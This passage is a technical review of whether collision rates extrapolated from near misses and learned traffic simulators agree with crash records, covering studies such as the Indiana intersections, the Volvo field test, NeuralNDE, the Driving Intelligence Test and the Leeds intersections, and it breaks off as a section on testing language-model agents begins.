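The probability of at least one collision is then P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where A and B are the two kinds of collision. Even without a joint model, this probability lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum. If P(A) is 0.001 and P(B) is 0.0005, the probability of at least one collision is between 0.001 and 0.0015. This range is much narrower than the uncertainty from ξ. A joint model is more useful when one variable measures how close the encounter came to a collision and the other measures how severe a collision would be, such as speed at impact. An analyst can then estimate the rate of severe collisions separately, which a model of TTC alone does not allow.

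## How extrapolated collision rates compare with crash records

The most direct test of extrapolation is to record near misses on real roads, estimate a collision rate from them and compare it with crash records. Two such tests, one on right-angle collisions at intersections and one on rear-end collisions, are published in enough detail to judge.

### Right-angle collisions at twelve intersections

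Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, used post-encroachment time (PET) to study collisions between vehicles on crossing roads at twelve intersections with traffic lights. They filmed each intersection for eight hours, according to their full report for the Indiana Department of Transportation, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*. Two automatic video systems were not accurate enough, so they measured PET frame by frame.

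Songchitruksa and Tarko divided each recording into 15-minute blocks and kept the one to three shortest post-encroachment times (PETs) from each, which left between 15 and 96 values per site. They then fitted an extension of the block maxima method and extrapolated to a PET of zero. The model let the typical PET vary with the number of short PETs in a block and, at four sites, with traffic volume. They did not use crash records to fit the model, so they could test it against the daytime right-angle crashes from 1997 to 2000.

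A crash count is itself a matter of chance. If y crashes happen in n years, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the yearly rate runs from

χ²(0.025; 2y) / (2n) to χ²(0.975; 2y + 2) / (2n),

where χ²(p; k) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. At the lower limit, y or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance of happening, and at the upper limit, y or fewer would. For y = 0 the lower limit is zero. All figures in this table are crashes per four years:

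| Recorded crashes | 95% Poisson interval | Extrapolated crashes | 95% interval of the extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–3.7 | 0 | 0–112 |
| 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 0 | 0–291 |
| 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 0.4 | 0–100 |
| 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 0 | 0–0.002 |
| 3 | 0.6–8.8 | 0 | 0–0 |
| 3 | 0.6–8.8 | 1.4 | 0–44 |
| 4 | 1.1–10.2 | 0 | 0–253 |
| 6 | 2.2–13.1 | 6.5 | 0–169 |
| 7 | 2.8–14.4 | 9.6 | 0–657 |
| 7 | 2.8–14.4 | 387 | 3.9–1,981 |
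| 7 | 2.8–14.4 | 0 | 0–0 |
| 18 | 10.7–28.4 | 36 | 0–850 |

Songchitruksa and Tarko report that seven of the twelve estimates lie within the Poisson interval. Two of those seven seem to be estimates of zero at sites that had one crash each. The true rate cannot be zero where a crash has happened, so strictly only five estimates lie within the interval.

The extrapolation gave a rate above zero at six of the twelve sites, and at five of these it was within a factor of three of the recorded count. It gave zero at the other six, although five of them had crashes. Without the site with 387 predicted crashes, the estimates add up to 53 crashes and the records to 51. These totals are close because errors cancel. One site accounts for 36 of the predicted crashes but only 18 of the recorded ones. The report gives a correlation of 0.93 between estimates and counts without the outlier, but this falls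 to about 0.64 if the site with 18 recorded crashes is also left out.

The extrapolation's intervals contain the recorded crash count at nine sites, but most of those intervals are too wide to be useful. At the other three sites, which recorded 1, 3 and 7 crashes, the intervals contain only values near zero and so exclude the recorded counts. The fitted tails at these sites end well short of a collision, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty about where the tails end.

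The two largest errors have plausible explanations. At the site where the method predicted 387 crashes, rush-hour queues backed up into the intersection, and vehicles crept past one another with very short PETs. A one-second PET in a queue is far less dangerous than one caused by a driver running a red light, but the model treated them alike. Songchitruksa and Tarko had already removed the slowest crossings at this site, but that did not solve the problem. At one site with seven crashes and an estimate of zero, it rained during the afternoon rush, and unusual weather can easily affect a sample of only eight hours. PETs there grew longer as traffic increased, probably because drivers took more care.

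A longer recording would help with both the weather and the width of the intervals. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that three to six weeks of observation would give intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crash counts. But they built the simulation so that the tail of the PET distribution gave the right crash rate, so it shows how much data the method needs if extrapolation works but doesn't test whether extrapolation works.

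### Rear-end collisions in 250,000 kilometers of driving

Åsljung's group at Chalmers and Volvo Cars tested extrapolation with cars that recorded their surroundings. Trained test drivers drove them about 250,000 km in Europe, mainly in Germany and Sweden. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) reports roughly 130,000 peaks in the brake threat number (BTN) and 140,000 in time-to-collision (TTC). The researchers checked the 600 most extreme peaks of each measure against video and sensor data, because a few false readings among them could change the extrapolation considerably.

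Three automatic rules for choosing a threshold gave these results for BTN, where a value of 1 counts as a collision:

| Rule | BTN threshold | Peaks above it | Shape parameter ξ | Distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.337 | 176 | −0.085 | More than 3.74 million km, with 95% confidence |
| B | 0.170 | 5,429 | 0.102 | 3 million km (90% interval 1.22 to 8.38 million) |
| C | 0.190 | 3,477 | 0.130 | Shortest of the three |

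The drivers had no collisions, so Nilsson and colleagues compared these distances with general crash statistics for rear-end collisions. They state that the reference distance lies within the 90% interval for every threshold, which places it between 3.74 and 8.38 million km. At that rate, the drivers would be expected to have 0.03 to 0.07 collisions in 250,000 km, so their own record provides almost no evidence about which estimate is right.

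Under rule B, which has a low threshold, the estimated crash rate for these drivers is about the same as other people's, while under rule A, which has a high threshold, it is far lower. Rule B uses thirty times as many peaks, and the estimated shape is fairly stable around its threshold, but the fitted curve departs from the data at BTN values above 0.4. Rule A's curve follows the most extreme events better, but it depends on about 0.1% of the peaks, several of which cluster around 0.55. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that drivers may behave differently as danger grows because they do not want to get too close to a collision, in which case moderate encounters would be a poor guide to severe ones.

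Åsljung considers the high-threshold result to be what one would expect of trained test drivers. That is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison. If these drivers are three times safer than average, the true distance between their collisions is 11 to 25 million km. That is outside rule B's interval, so its agreement with the crash statistics would be a coincidence. If they are no safer than average, rule B is about right and rule A's best estimate is much too optimistic. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, call the estimates reasonable in relation to crash statistics. The data support that conclusion, but they aren't enough to determine which threshold to trust.

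Extrapolation could greatly reduce the driving distance needed. Showing more than 3.74 million km between collisions by counting collisions alone would have required 11.2 million km of driving without one, 45 times the length of the test. Matching rule B's interval would have required about 15 million km and five collisions. Both comparisons assume the fitted tail is correct up to a BTN of 1, nearly twice the level at which the largest peaks clustered.

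### Why TTC predicted no collisions at all

TTC gave a very different estimate for the same drivers and roads. All three rules gave nearly the same threshold, between 2.43 and 2.48 seconds, and ξ was between −0.17 and −0.19. The fitted tail ended before contact, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, so the model predicted that the drivers would never have a rear-end collision. By the usual signs, the TTC fit looked better than the BTN fit because the three thresholds were so close. Agreement between threshold rules is therefore poor evidence that an extrapolation is accurate.

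Speed explains much of the failure. Most of the 1,000 most extreme TTC values came from cars moving slower than 10 m/s, but almost none of the 1,000 most extreme BTN values did. The TTC tail was therefore mostly encounters in slow traffic, where a short TTC is often harmless, and included few high-speed encounters where braking might fail.

An earlier comparison on a smaller part of the field data had a similar result. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found that a measure tied to the point where a collision becomes inevitable was more robust than one tied to the collision itself. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) conclude that the choice of measure significantly affects what one infers from the data.

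TTC can still work for other types of collision. Nilsson and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which it was a good predictor of head-on collisions during overtaking. In overtaking, TTC is directly linked to the time a driver has left to finish the maneuver, so a given value means much the same thing each time. Success in predicting one type of collision is therefore little reason to trust the same measure for another.

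### Newer studies and what they were compared with

More recent work has mostly improved the models without adding comparisons with crashes. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applies BTN to field data from Volvo Cars vehicles and chooses the threshold by several criteria at once. It reports a mean time between failures (the inverse of the failure rate) with confidence intervals. Its abstract mentions no check against recorded collisions. Combining criteria may make the choice of threshold more consistent, but the TTC result above shows that a consistently chosen threshold can still be wrong.

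*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings from Waymo's cars in three American cities. It takes the smallest two-dimensional TTC for each pair of vehicles in 20-second blocks, and lets the risk depend on the vehicles' speed and acceleration. Its best models lowered the deviance information criterion (DIC) by 6% to 11%. DIC measures how well a model fits the near misses, with a penalty for complexity. Two models with similar scores could still extrapolate to very different collision rates, as the fits for negated and reciprocal TTC did in the earlier example.

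Crash records would be hard to match to these data because Waymo removed exact locations, dates and times to protect privacy. The study also estimates risk in the traffic that Waymo's cars recorded, not how often Waymo's own software crashes.

In the later Miami study by Anis and colleagues, a predictive check gave an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.75 to 0.89, depending on the type of near miss and location. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen safe one. Multiplying every estimated risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, so even a perfect AUC would not show that the estimated collision rate is correct.

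*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* relates the post-encroachment times of 4,189 lane changes to lane-change crashes on freeways. But *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023), the main review of the field, still describes the relationship between near misses and observed crashes as a critical research need after more than two decades of extreme value models. Its list of open problems includes how to sample extremes, how many are enough and which measure to use, and these choices decided the outcome in both tests above.

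### How little a crash count can reject

Suppose a site has three crashes in three years. The 95% Poisson interval for its yearly crash rate is 0.21 to 2.92, a 14-fold range. Extrapolated rates of 0.3 and 2.5 crashes a year would therefore both be consistent with the crash record.

The chance of catching a bad estimate is therefore low. If the true rate is one collision a year, an estimate of a tenth of that rate would still fall inside the three-year interval 42% of the time, and an estimate of a third would do so 65% of the time. These figures treat the extrapolated rate as exact. A test should also allow for the extrapolation's own uncertainty, in which case even larger errors can go unnoticed.

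Pooling sites makes the test more precise. Twelve such sites would have about 36 crashes in three years, and the interval for 36 crashes covers only a twofold range, from 25 to 50. The test would almost certainly detect a threefold error common to all the sites. But a pooled total can also match the crash records because errors cancel, as nearly happened in Indiana, so a convincing test needs enough crashes to compare sites or collision types separately.

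Underreporting adds an error that more data won't remove. An extrapolation to a PET of zero counts every contact, however light, while police records leave out many minor crashes. Waymo cites a figure of 60% for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported. If that share also applied to the Indiana site with 18 recorded crashes, the true number would be 45, and the estimate of 36, twice the recorded count, would be somewhat too low. The unreported share is probably smaller for right-angle crashes, which tend to be more violent than parking collisions, but nobody measured it at these sites.

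A driver may still steer clear at a brake threat number (BTN) of 1, so the predicted number of events would exceed the number of collisions even if the extrapolation were perfect. An analyst can attribute an estimate above the record to underreporting or, with BTN, to steering, and an estimate below it to chance.

Agreement is even easier to reach because analysts choose the measure, the block length, the covariates and which events to filter out, as well as the threshold. For the field test, Nilsson and colleagues note that the low threshold could be a good one because its results are close to crash statistics. If analysts select it for that reason, the crash statistics are no longer an independent test. Excluding the Indiana outlier before calculating the correlation has a similar effect, even with a stated reason. A stricter test would fix all these choices, including the rules for excluding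 sites, before anyone looked at the crash counts.

### When the driver is software that changes

Automated systems differ from the human drivers in these tests in ways that could change the tail. If people back off as an encounter becomes dangerous, that may explain why the steepest part of the BTN curve fell off so quickly. Software backs off only if its developers program it to, and objects it fails to detect may leave no near misses in its log. In 2017, Åsljung named data from automated vehicles as the next step, and in 2022 still wanted a larger field test to show that the estimates were credible. Morando's *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* compares BTN with and without a system that keeps the distance to the car ahead. This is a step toward automation, but the dataset is small and a human driver remains in charge.

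Updates shorten the time available to test each release. Pooling data from several releases reduces the driving needed, but if nine tenths of the miles come from earlier releases and the new one crashes three times as often, the combined rate is only 20% higher than the rate for the earlier releases.

A large fleet now drives enough to measure its rate of minor crashes directly, without extrapolation. Waymo's cars averaged about 400,000 driverless miles a day between the end of 2024 and the end of June 2026, a pace that covers the distance of the Chalmers and Volvo test in about nine hours. In six weeks on the road, a software release would cover about 17 million miles. If the rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found still holds, the release would have about 22 such crashes. The 95% interval for 22 crashes is 14 to 33, which is precise enough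 to detect a tripling of the crash rate.

At Waymo's rate of 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, we would expect 0.17 such crashes in the same six weeks, and only about three over the fleet's whole 271.3 million miles. The interval for this rate runs from 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, again a 14-fold range. Its upper end is still less than a sixth of the human rate.

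A developer with a hundredth of Waymo's mileage would drive about 170,000 miles in six weeks, roughly the length of the Chalmers and Volvo test, and expect 0.2 minor crashes at the same rate. Extrapolation would help such a developer most, but with so few crashes the developer would have the least chance of checking it. A large operator could check the method by extrapolating from the near misses of one release and comparing the result with that release's minor crashes, but none of the studies above did this.

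### Agreement on collisions, little evidence on severity

Extrapolation can give a rate of the right order of magnitude for right-angle and rear-end collisions, as it did at five of the Indiana sites and, with a low BTN threshold, in the European field test. It can also be far off, predicting 387 crashes where there were 7, or none where crashes do happen. An estimate above zero from a suitable measure therefore deserves some weight as a rough figure, but an estimate of exactly zero deserves hardly any. Five of the six Indiana sites with an estimate of zero had crashes, and so did drivers in general on the roads where the TTC estimate was zero.

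Neither test compared predicted and recorded deaths or serious injuries. PET and TTC reach zero in both light bumps and fatal crashes, and Åsljung says measures that include severity still need to be developed. An analyst could multiply the extrapolated collision rate by the share of human crashes that cause serious injuries. But this brings back the fixed ratio that extreme value theory was supposed to make unnecessary, and the ratio may not hold for an automated driver. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, while its rate of serious crashes is about 95% below. The two comparisons cover different periods and places, but if both are roughly right, applying the human ratio to Waymo's minor crashes would overestimate its serious ones several times over. For a system that avoids light bumps but fails at high speed, the same calculation would underestimate serious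 crashes.

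## Learned traffic simulators checked against crash records

Traffic simulators that learn from ordinary driving usually produce far too many crashes. To get a realistic crash rate, developers can adjust the simulator until its crashes match police records, or they can ignore the simulated crashes and extrapolate from simulated near misses. Either method can produce a rate that agrees with the records, but the agreement tests whether the model is accurate only if the rate is a prediction, meaning that nobody used the recorded rate to adjust the model. If developers calibrated the model by adjusting it until it reproduced the recorded rate, the two can agree even when the simulated drivers behave nothing like people.

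### How NeuralNDE filters its crashes

Yan and colleagues took the first approach with NeuralNDE, their simulator of the busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. It advances in steps of 0.4 seconds:

1. A behavior network reads the positions and headings of up to 32 vehicles over the last two seconds and predicts each vehicle's next position as a Gaussian distribution. The network is a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and it processes vehicles the way a language model processes words.
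2. The simulator draws a next position for every vehicle and checks whether any two would overlap.
3. If two would, a component called the conflict critic accepts the crash with a fixed probability, which depends on the type of crash (rear-end, sideswipe and so on).
4. If the critic rejects the crash, a second network, the safety mapping network, moves the vehicles to nearby safe positions. It learned to do this from random examples in which a simple rule pushed two vehicles apart.

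The group trained the behavior network by maximum likelihood, together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell simulated trajectories from real ones. Training the behavior network to fool the discriminator reduces the drift that builds up in long rollouts. Crashes were still far too frequent, so Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probabilities from crash records. They begin with one probability p for all types of crash, run the simulation, and update

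p_new = p_old × (recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate)

until the two rates agree. They then give each crash type j its own probability:

p_j = p × (share of type j in the records / share of type j in the simulation).

Suppose the simulation produces 50 times too many crashes when the acceptance probability p is 0.1. The next value of p is 0.1/50 = 0.002. If rear-end crashes then make up 20% of the simulated crashes but 30% of the recorded ones, their acceptance probability rises to 0.002 × 30/20 = 0.003.

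After calibration, the simulator produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometer over about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in the crash records. The recorded rate, about 195 crashes per million miles, is 65 times Michigan's statewide rate because the records cover only a crash-prone roundabout.

### Which of NeuralNDE's results were predictions

The matches in crash rate and crash types both result from calibration. With six types, for instance, six probabilities could be adjusted to match six figures, the total rate and five independent shares. Almost any behavior network could match these figures if it produced enough crashes of each type. The critic can only remove crashes, so it can't supply a type that the network never produces.

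Chen and colleagues object that the critic's correction spans several orders of magnitude, and Yan and colleagues themselves report that the safety mapping network reduces the error in the crash rate by a similar factor. If that factor is 1,000, real drivers would have avoided 999 of every 1,000 predicted crashes. The critic selects the one to keep at random from crashes of the same type, so nothing ensures that it resembles a real crash.

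The correction is more likely needed because errors accumulate over a rollout and make crashes too frequent. Chen and colleagues suspect that it makes up for the Gaussian's underestimate of risky behavior, but an underestimate would leave the network with too few crashes, and the critic cannot add any.

Yan and colleagues report good agreement on crash severity, the distance between vehicles in close encounters, and post-encroachment time (PET). These three comparisons come closer to prediction because the calibration did not target them. Severity is a weak test, since it depends heavily on crash type, which the group had calibrated. The distance comparison covers all vehicles less than 10 meters apart, and in a busy roundabout many of those are probably just queuing or driving side by side.

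PET is the most informative of the three because the filter should distort it by turning each rejected crash into a very close pass. With a factor of 1,000, there would be one such pass for every 8 kilometers driven and about 1,000 for every crash, whereas the 100-Car study recorded 11 near-crashes per crash. The agreement on PET suggests that the distortion is smaller than this. However, both the recordings and the simulation use steps of 0.4 seconds, so they show little detail among the shortest PETs, where the distortion should be greatest.

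### Other places and automated vehicles

Yan and colleagues also modeled a roundabout in Aachen, Germany, but compared the model with real traffic only for normal driving. In another experiment, they joined an intersection and a roundabout into a small network and used traffic from the rule-based simulator SUMO in place of real traffic. Neither experiment shows whether the acceptance probabilities from Ann Arbor would give the right crash rate at other sites. If every new site needs its own crash records, the method cannot predict the crash rate of an unbuilt road.

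Applying the calibration to an automated vehicle is harder still. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around one. Even if they don't, the filter can distort the vehicle's estimated crash rate. Suppose the network predicts 1,000 crashes for every real one, only one of the 1,000 is of a kind that really happens, and the critic accepts one in 1,000. An automated car that avoids 90% of the realistic crashes and 50% of the others is really ten times safer than a human driver. In the simulation, about 500 of the 1,000 predicted crashes remain, the critic again accepts one in 1,000, and the car looks only twice as safe. Its estimated crash rate mostly reflects how well it avoids the unrealistic crashes the network predicts.

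### The Driving Intelligence Test: calibrating causes

The Driving Intelligence Test was used to estimate that the Autoware driving system crashes about a thousand times as often as human drivers. The same Michigan group developed it, but this method calibrates the causes of crashes instead of filtering the crashes themselves. In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues used rule-based background traffic. The cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, fitted to recordings from Waymo and the 100-Car study, and change lanes by a standard rule. These cars are designed not to crash, so the group added human error. At each step, every simulated driver has some probability of ignoring another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign for a certain time.

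Liu and colleagues explain the calibration in Part I of a two-part paper from October 2026. Let R_k be the recorded frequency of crash type k, let A_ki be the contribution of error i to that type, and let I_i be the factor by which the calibration scales the probability of error i. If crashes increase in proportion to errors, the simulated frequency of type k is

R̂_k = Σ_i A_ki I_i.

The program chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimize the sum of |R̂_k − R_k| over all crash types. Proportionality holds only for small changes, so the group reruns the simulation with the new probabilities and repeats the adjustment until the crash frequencies stabilize.

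The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. In Part II, Liu and colleagues present this match, along with one in crash types and locations, as confirmation that the simulation is faithful. But according to the 2025 version, the error probabilities were calibrated to the Michigan data so that crash rate, types and locations would all match, so this agreement, too, is a result of calibration. The group had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

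The target rate may not suit the simulated roads either. It is a statewide average, but the simulation covers Mcity, a closed test facility with six signalized intersections and three roundabouts. Real roads with that many junctions could easily have a higher crash rate, as the Ann Arbor roundabout does.

Still, simulating human drivers' lapses of attention should carry over to traffic with automated vehicles better than NeuralNDE's acceptance probabilities do. A simulated driver who overlooks the car ahead can also overlook an automated car, which then has time to react. The crash rate does not depend on a random decision 0.4 seconds before impact.

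The weak point is that crash records contain little information about how long lapses last. Frequent one-second lapses and rare four-second lapses could produce the same crash rate among human drivers. An automated car that can escape any lapse of up to two seconds would almost never crash in traffic with one-second lapses, but would still crash in traffic with four-second lapses. The model also uses one mechanism for several kinds of error. According to research cited in Part I, about 41% of crashes are due to failures of recognition, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. A driver who misjudges a gap or falls asleep behaves differently from one who briefly overlooks a single vehicle.

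None of this changes the conclusion about Autoware. Even if the calibration made Autoware's estimated crash rate ten times too high, it would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver.

The estimate also leaves out some failures. The group gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles, so camera and lidar errors could not cause a crash. The 2025 version excludes runs in which the car got stuck on its route, although a car stopped in traffic can be hit from behind. Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware in a real Lincoln on the Mcity track, where it drove among virtual cars and had various crashes consistent with the simulation. This test checks the simulated vehicle but cannot reveal errors in the behavior model, because the same model controlled the virtual cars.

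### CrashSim: copying how real crashes unfold

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses crash data to make individual simulated crashes more realistic. Its system, CrashSim, starts from ordinary traffic scenes in the public nuScenes dataset. GPT-4o, which handles both images and text, takes a bird's-eye view of the scene as input and picks a vehicle that could plausibly endanger the test car. Its prompt includes statistics on how common each type of crash is.

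CrashSim then searches a library of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 for one with similar motion. It takes six seconds of movement from the best match, along with the moments when danger arose, emergency braking began and the vehicles collided. A diffusion model generates the new scene by turning random noise into trajectories step by step. At each of the last few steps, CrashSim nudges the trajectories toward the retrieved motion and toward a collision.

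The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence of events in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without the library. Vehicles in two earlier crash generators mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. CrashSim's mix of five broad crash categories had a total variation distance of 0.093 from the real mix, so about 9% of its crashes would have to change category to match. Without the GPT-4o step, the distance was 0.281. Lane-change crashes are still too common, which Peng, Guo and colleagues attribute to the many cars in adjacent lanes in nuScenes.

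These results also partly reflect calibration, since the program copies its timing from recorded crashes and gives GPT-4o the real crash statistics. The added realism may still help find weaknesses in planners. The group built nuCrash, a set of over 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes, and tested five planners on it. On a normalized scale, the gap between the best and worst planner was 0.58, compared with 0.08 in the original scenes.

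Like any catalog of dangerous situations, nuCrash cannot provide a failure rate. Weighting its scenes by how often each crash type appears in police records would not solve this, because the result would still miss crashes that a planner causes in situations people handle without trouble.

### Extrapolating from simulated near misses in Leeds

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) took the second approach in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They wanted a method for comparing road designs before they are built, so they set up their simulations without crash records or trajectories from the sites. They simulated five signalized intersections in Leeds with Control-ITRA, a learned model from the company Inverted AI, trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic in 19 countries. For comparison, they ran the Wiedemann model,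 a rule-based model of how drivers follow one another, with SUMO's default settings.

Each model simulated the weekday morning rush hour five times per intersection. Control-ITRA is meant for scenes of up to 20 seconds, so the group ran it in ten-second segments, and each simulated hour took about ten hours to compute. They recorded the smallest two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC) in each conflict and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the negated values beyond a threshold. They fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the five predictions, then also fitted the pooled data from all five hours. They compared the results with police-reported crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023.

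The table shows the learned model's results in crashes per year. The two predictions for site a were calculated from the study's average errors, and the last column was calculated from its fitted parameters.

| Site | Recorded (95% Poisson interval) | Average of five fits | Pooled fit | Where the pooled tail ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 (0.21–2.92) | about 1 | about 1 | 0.11 s past contact |
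| b | 1 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0.03 s past contact |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.23 s short of contact |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 0.60 s past contact |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.06 s past contact |

The averaged predictions fall inside the interval at all five sites, and the pooled predictions do so at three. The Wiedemann model predicted zero crashes at every site. At four sites its estimated shape parameter was below −1, a range where maximum likelihood estimation fails. This was probably because the model's smallest TTCs clustered around a few values. The Intelligent Driver Model did no better. Liu, Prato and Markkula point out that earlier studies obtained usable predictions from the Wiedemann model by first calibrating it to trajectories from the sites, a step that would be impossible for an intersection that doesn't exist yet.

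The learned model also resembled real traffic more closely than the Wiedemann model did. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its TTCs and field data from other signalized intersections was 0.025, against 0.106 for the Wiedemann model. For speeds, the divergences were 0.096 and 0.292. The Leeds study describes the field speeds as data from signalized intersections, but they come from the NeuralNDE paper, whose real recordings are of roundabouts. Cars drive slowly in roundabouts, so the speed comparison may overstate the learned model's realism, since it produced no speeds above 10 m/s (about 22 mph).

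### The learned model's own crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula also counted the crashes in the learned simulation and scaled the counts up to a year. This gave zero crashes a year at three sites, 1,752 at site c and 47,304 at site d. They conclude that current learned models can produce realistic conflicts but not yet realistic crashes.

The zeros are not evidence for or against the model. At one crash a year, the expected number in five hours is 0.0006, so an accurate model would almost certainly produce none. But a model with a rate of 5,000 crashes a year would also have about a 6% chance of producing none. A single crash in five hours, the smallest result above zero, would scale up to 8,760/5 = 1,752 a year.

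The model's crash rate at site d is about 18,000 times too high. Its estimate is based on 27 simulated crashes and has a 95% Poisson interval of about 31,000 to 69,000 crashes a year, while the records show 2.67. The model's rate at site c also appears far too high, even though it is based on a single crash, because its interval starts at 44 a year.

Site d also shows that the extrapolation cannot predict crashes in the simulation it is based on. It predicts 2.11 crashes a year, or 0.0012 in five hours, but the simulation had 27 in that time. Most of the simulated crashes must therefore come from a different process than the near misses, presumably from model errors that end in contact without a series of milder cases. This is convenient here, because the extrapolation leaves out the spurious crashes. But it would also leave out real crashes that had no matching near misses, such as those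 caused by drivers falling asleep.

### How much the agreement proves

The sites had too few recorded crashes for a demanding test. Any single guess between 1.15 and 1.86 crashes a year, applied to every site, would fall inside all five intervals. Guessing one crash a year everywhere gives a mean absolute error of 0.53, smaller than the study's 0.61 for the averaged fits and 0.56 for the pooled ones. The guess's root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 0.82, the same as for the averaged fits and worse than the pooled fits' 0.62. The guess relies on knowing roughly how often such intersections have crashes. The simulation had no such information, so predicting the right order of magnitude would be an achievement.

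The Wiedemann model's mean error of 0.67 is nearly as low, but it covers only site c because the study excluded the four invalid fits. Counting zero crashes at all five sites would give a mean error of 1.13.

The fitted tails are also fragile. At four of the five sites, the pooled tail ends within a quarter of a second of contact. At site c it ends before contact, so the predicted rate is exactly zero, but two crashes happened there in three years. At site b it extends only 0.03 seconds past contact, and small changes in the parameters would move the prediction anywhere from zero to several times its current value.

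This fragility may explain why the averaged fits did better. At site b, they predict 1.79 crashes a year while the pooled fit predicts 0.01, although both use the same five simulated hours. A fit whose tail ends too early adds zero to the average, while one whose tail extends too far can add a lot. For example, four predictions of zero and one of 8.95 would average 1.79. Random error in the fits therefore tends to raise the average, and the successful predictions at sites b and c may be due more to this error than to the simulated traffic. Confidence intervals would have revealed the problem, but the study gives none for its predictions.

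### The missing number of near misses

A more basic problem is the formula that turns a fitted tail into crashes per year. The study prints it as

N = R × T/t,

where R is the probability from the fitted tail, T is the 8,760 hours in a year and t is the number of hours simulated. But R applies to a single near miss, so the formula also needs the number of near misses n observed in the t hours:

N = n × R × T/t.

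Without n, the formula is right only if each period contains exactly one near miss. It would suit block maxima, but this study used peaks over a threshold.

Judging by the reported numbers, the calculation also seems to have left out n. At site d, the pooled fit has a threshold of 0.8 seconds, σ = 0.21 and ξ = −0.15, so R = (1 − 0.15 × 0.8/0.21)^(1/0.15), or about 0.0035. Multiplying R by 8,760/5 gives about 6 crashes a year, whereas the study reports 2.11. Rounding of the parameters accounts for some of the difference. Including n would make the gap much larger, because even 20 near misses, the practical minimum Belzile and Davison suggest for a fit, would give about 120 crashes a year.

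If each simulated hour had 20 near misses beyond the threshold, the averaged predictions would rise to about 20, 36, 5, 85 and 10 crashes a year at the five sites. All five predictions, which now fall within their intervals, would then lie above them by factors of 2 to 16.

The formula treats every hour of the year as a weekday rush hour, a simplification that works in the opposite direction by making the predictions too high. If a year had only as many near misses as 2,500 rush hours, the corrected predictions would fall by a factor of 3.5, and only the prediction for site c would be back within its interval. Unreported crashes could explain some of the remaining excess, but hardly all of it.

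As they stand, the Leeds results therefore don't show that near misses from a learned simulator predict the number of crashes. They do support the weaker claim that the learned model produces a smoother and more realistic range of near misses than rule-based models with default settings. Site d, which had the most crashes, also had the highest prediction under both methods. But a random guess has a 20% chance of picking the worst of five sites, and restoring n could change the order because thresholds and numbers of near misses differ between sites. Liu, Prato and Markkula could settle much of this by publishing the number of near misses used in each fit and recalculating the predictions.

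### Testing on crash records held back from calibration

Calibrated simulators still need to be tested on crash records not used in the calibration. For NeuralNDE, this would mean using the acceptance probabilities from Ann Arbor to predict the crash rate at a second roundabout. For the Driving Intelligence Test, it would mean setting the lapses from crashes in one city and using them to predict the number and types of crashes in another.

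The five Leeds intersections had too few crashes for such a test. They recorded 17 in total over three years, which gives a 95% interval of 3.3 to 9.1 crashes a year for all five combined. That is enough to reject the corrected predictions in the example above, which add up to about 155 a year, but not enough to judge each site separately.

To show that a simulator is accurate for automated vehicles, someone would have to use it to predict the crash rate of a system that already has a long record on public roads. Waymo could simulate one software release in calibrated traffic, predict how many minor crashes its fleet would have in six weeks, and compare that number with the roughly 20 expected at the rate found by Teoh and colleagues. The Michigan group tested Autoware because it is open-source and widely used by researchers, but Autoware has no comparable public crash record to check the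 estimate against.

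## Rare failures of language-model agents: simulated users and extrapolated risk

Language models now work as agents that answer customers, look up records and issue refunds, and their developers need to know how often they will do something seriously wrong. The agent under test is a language model with its tools, and its surroundings are mostly the people who write to it. Developers test it with either a second language model that plays those people or a sample of queries like the ones they expect. Either one serves the same purpose as the behavior model in traffic. The counterpart of a near miss is a query that the agent nearly always handles well but that has a small, measurable chance of producing a bad output.

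### How a language model plays the customer

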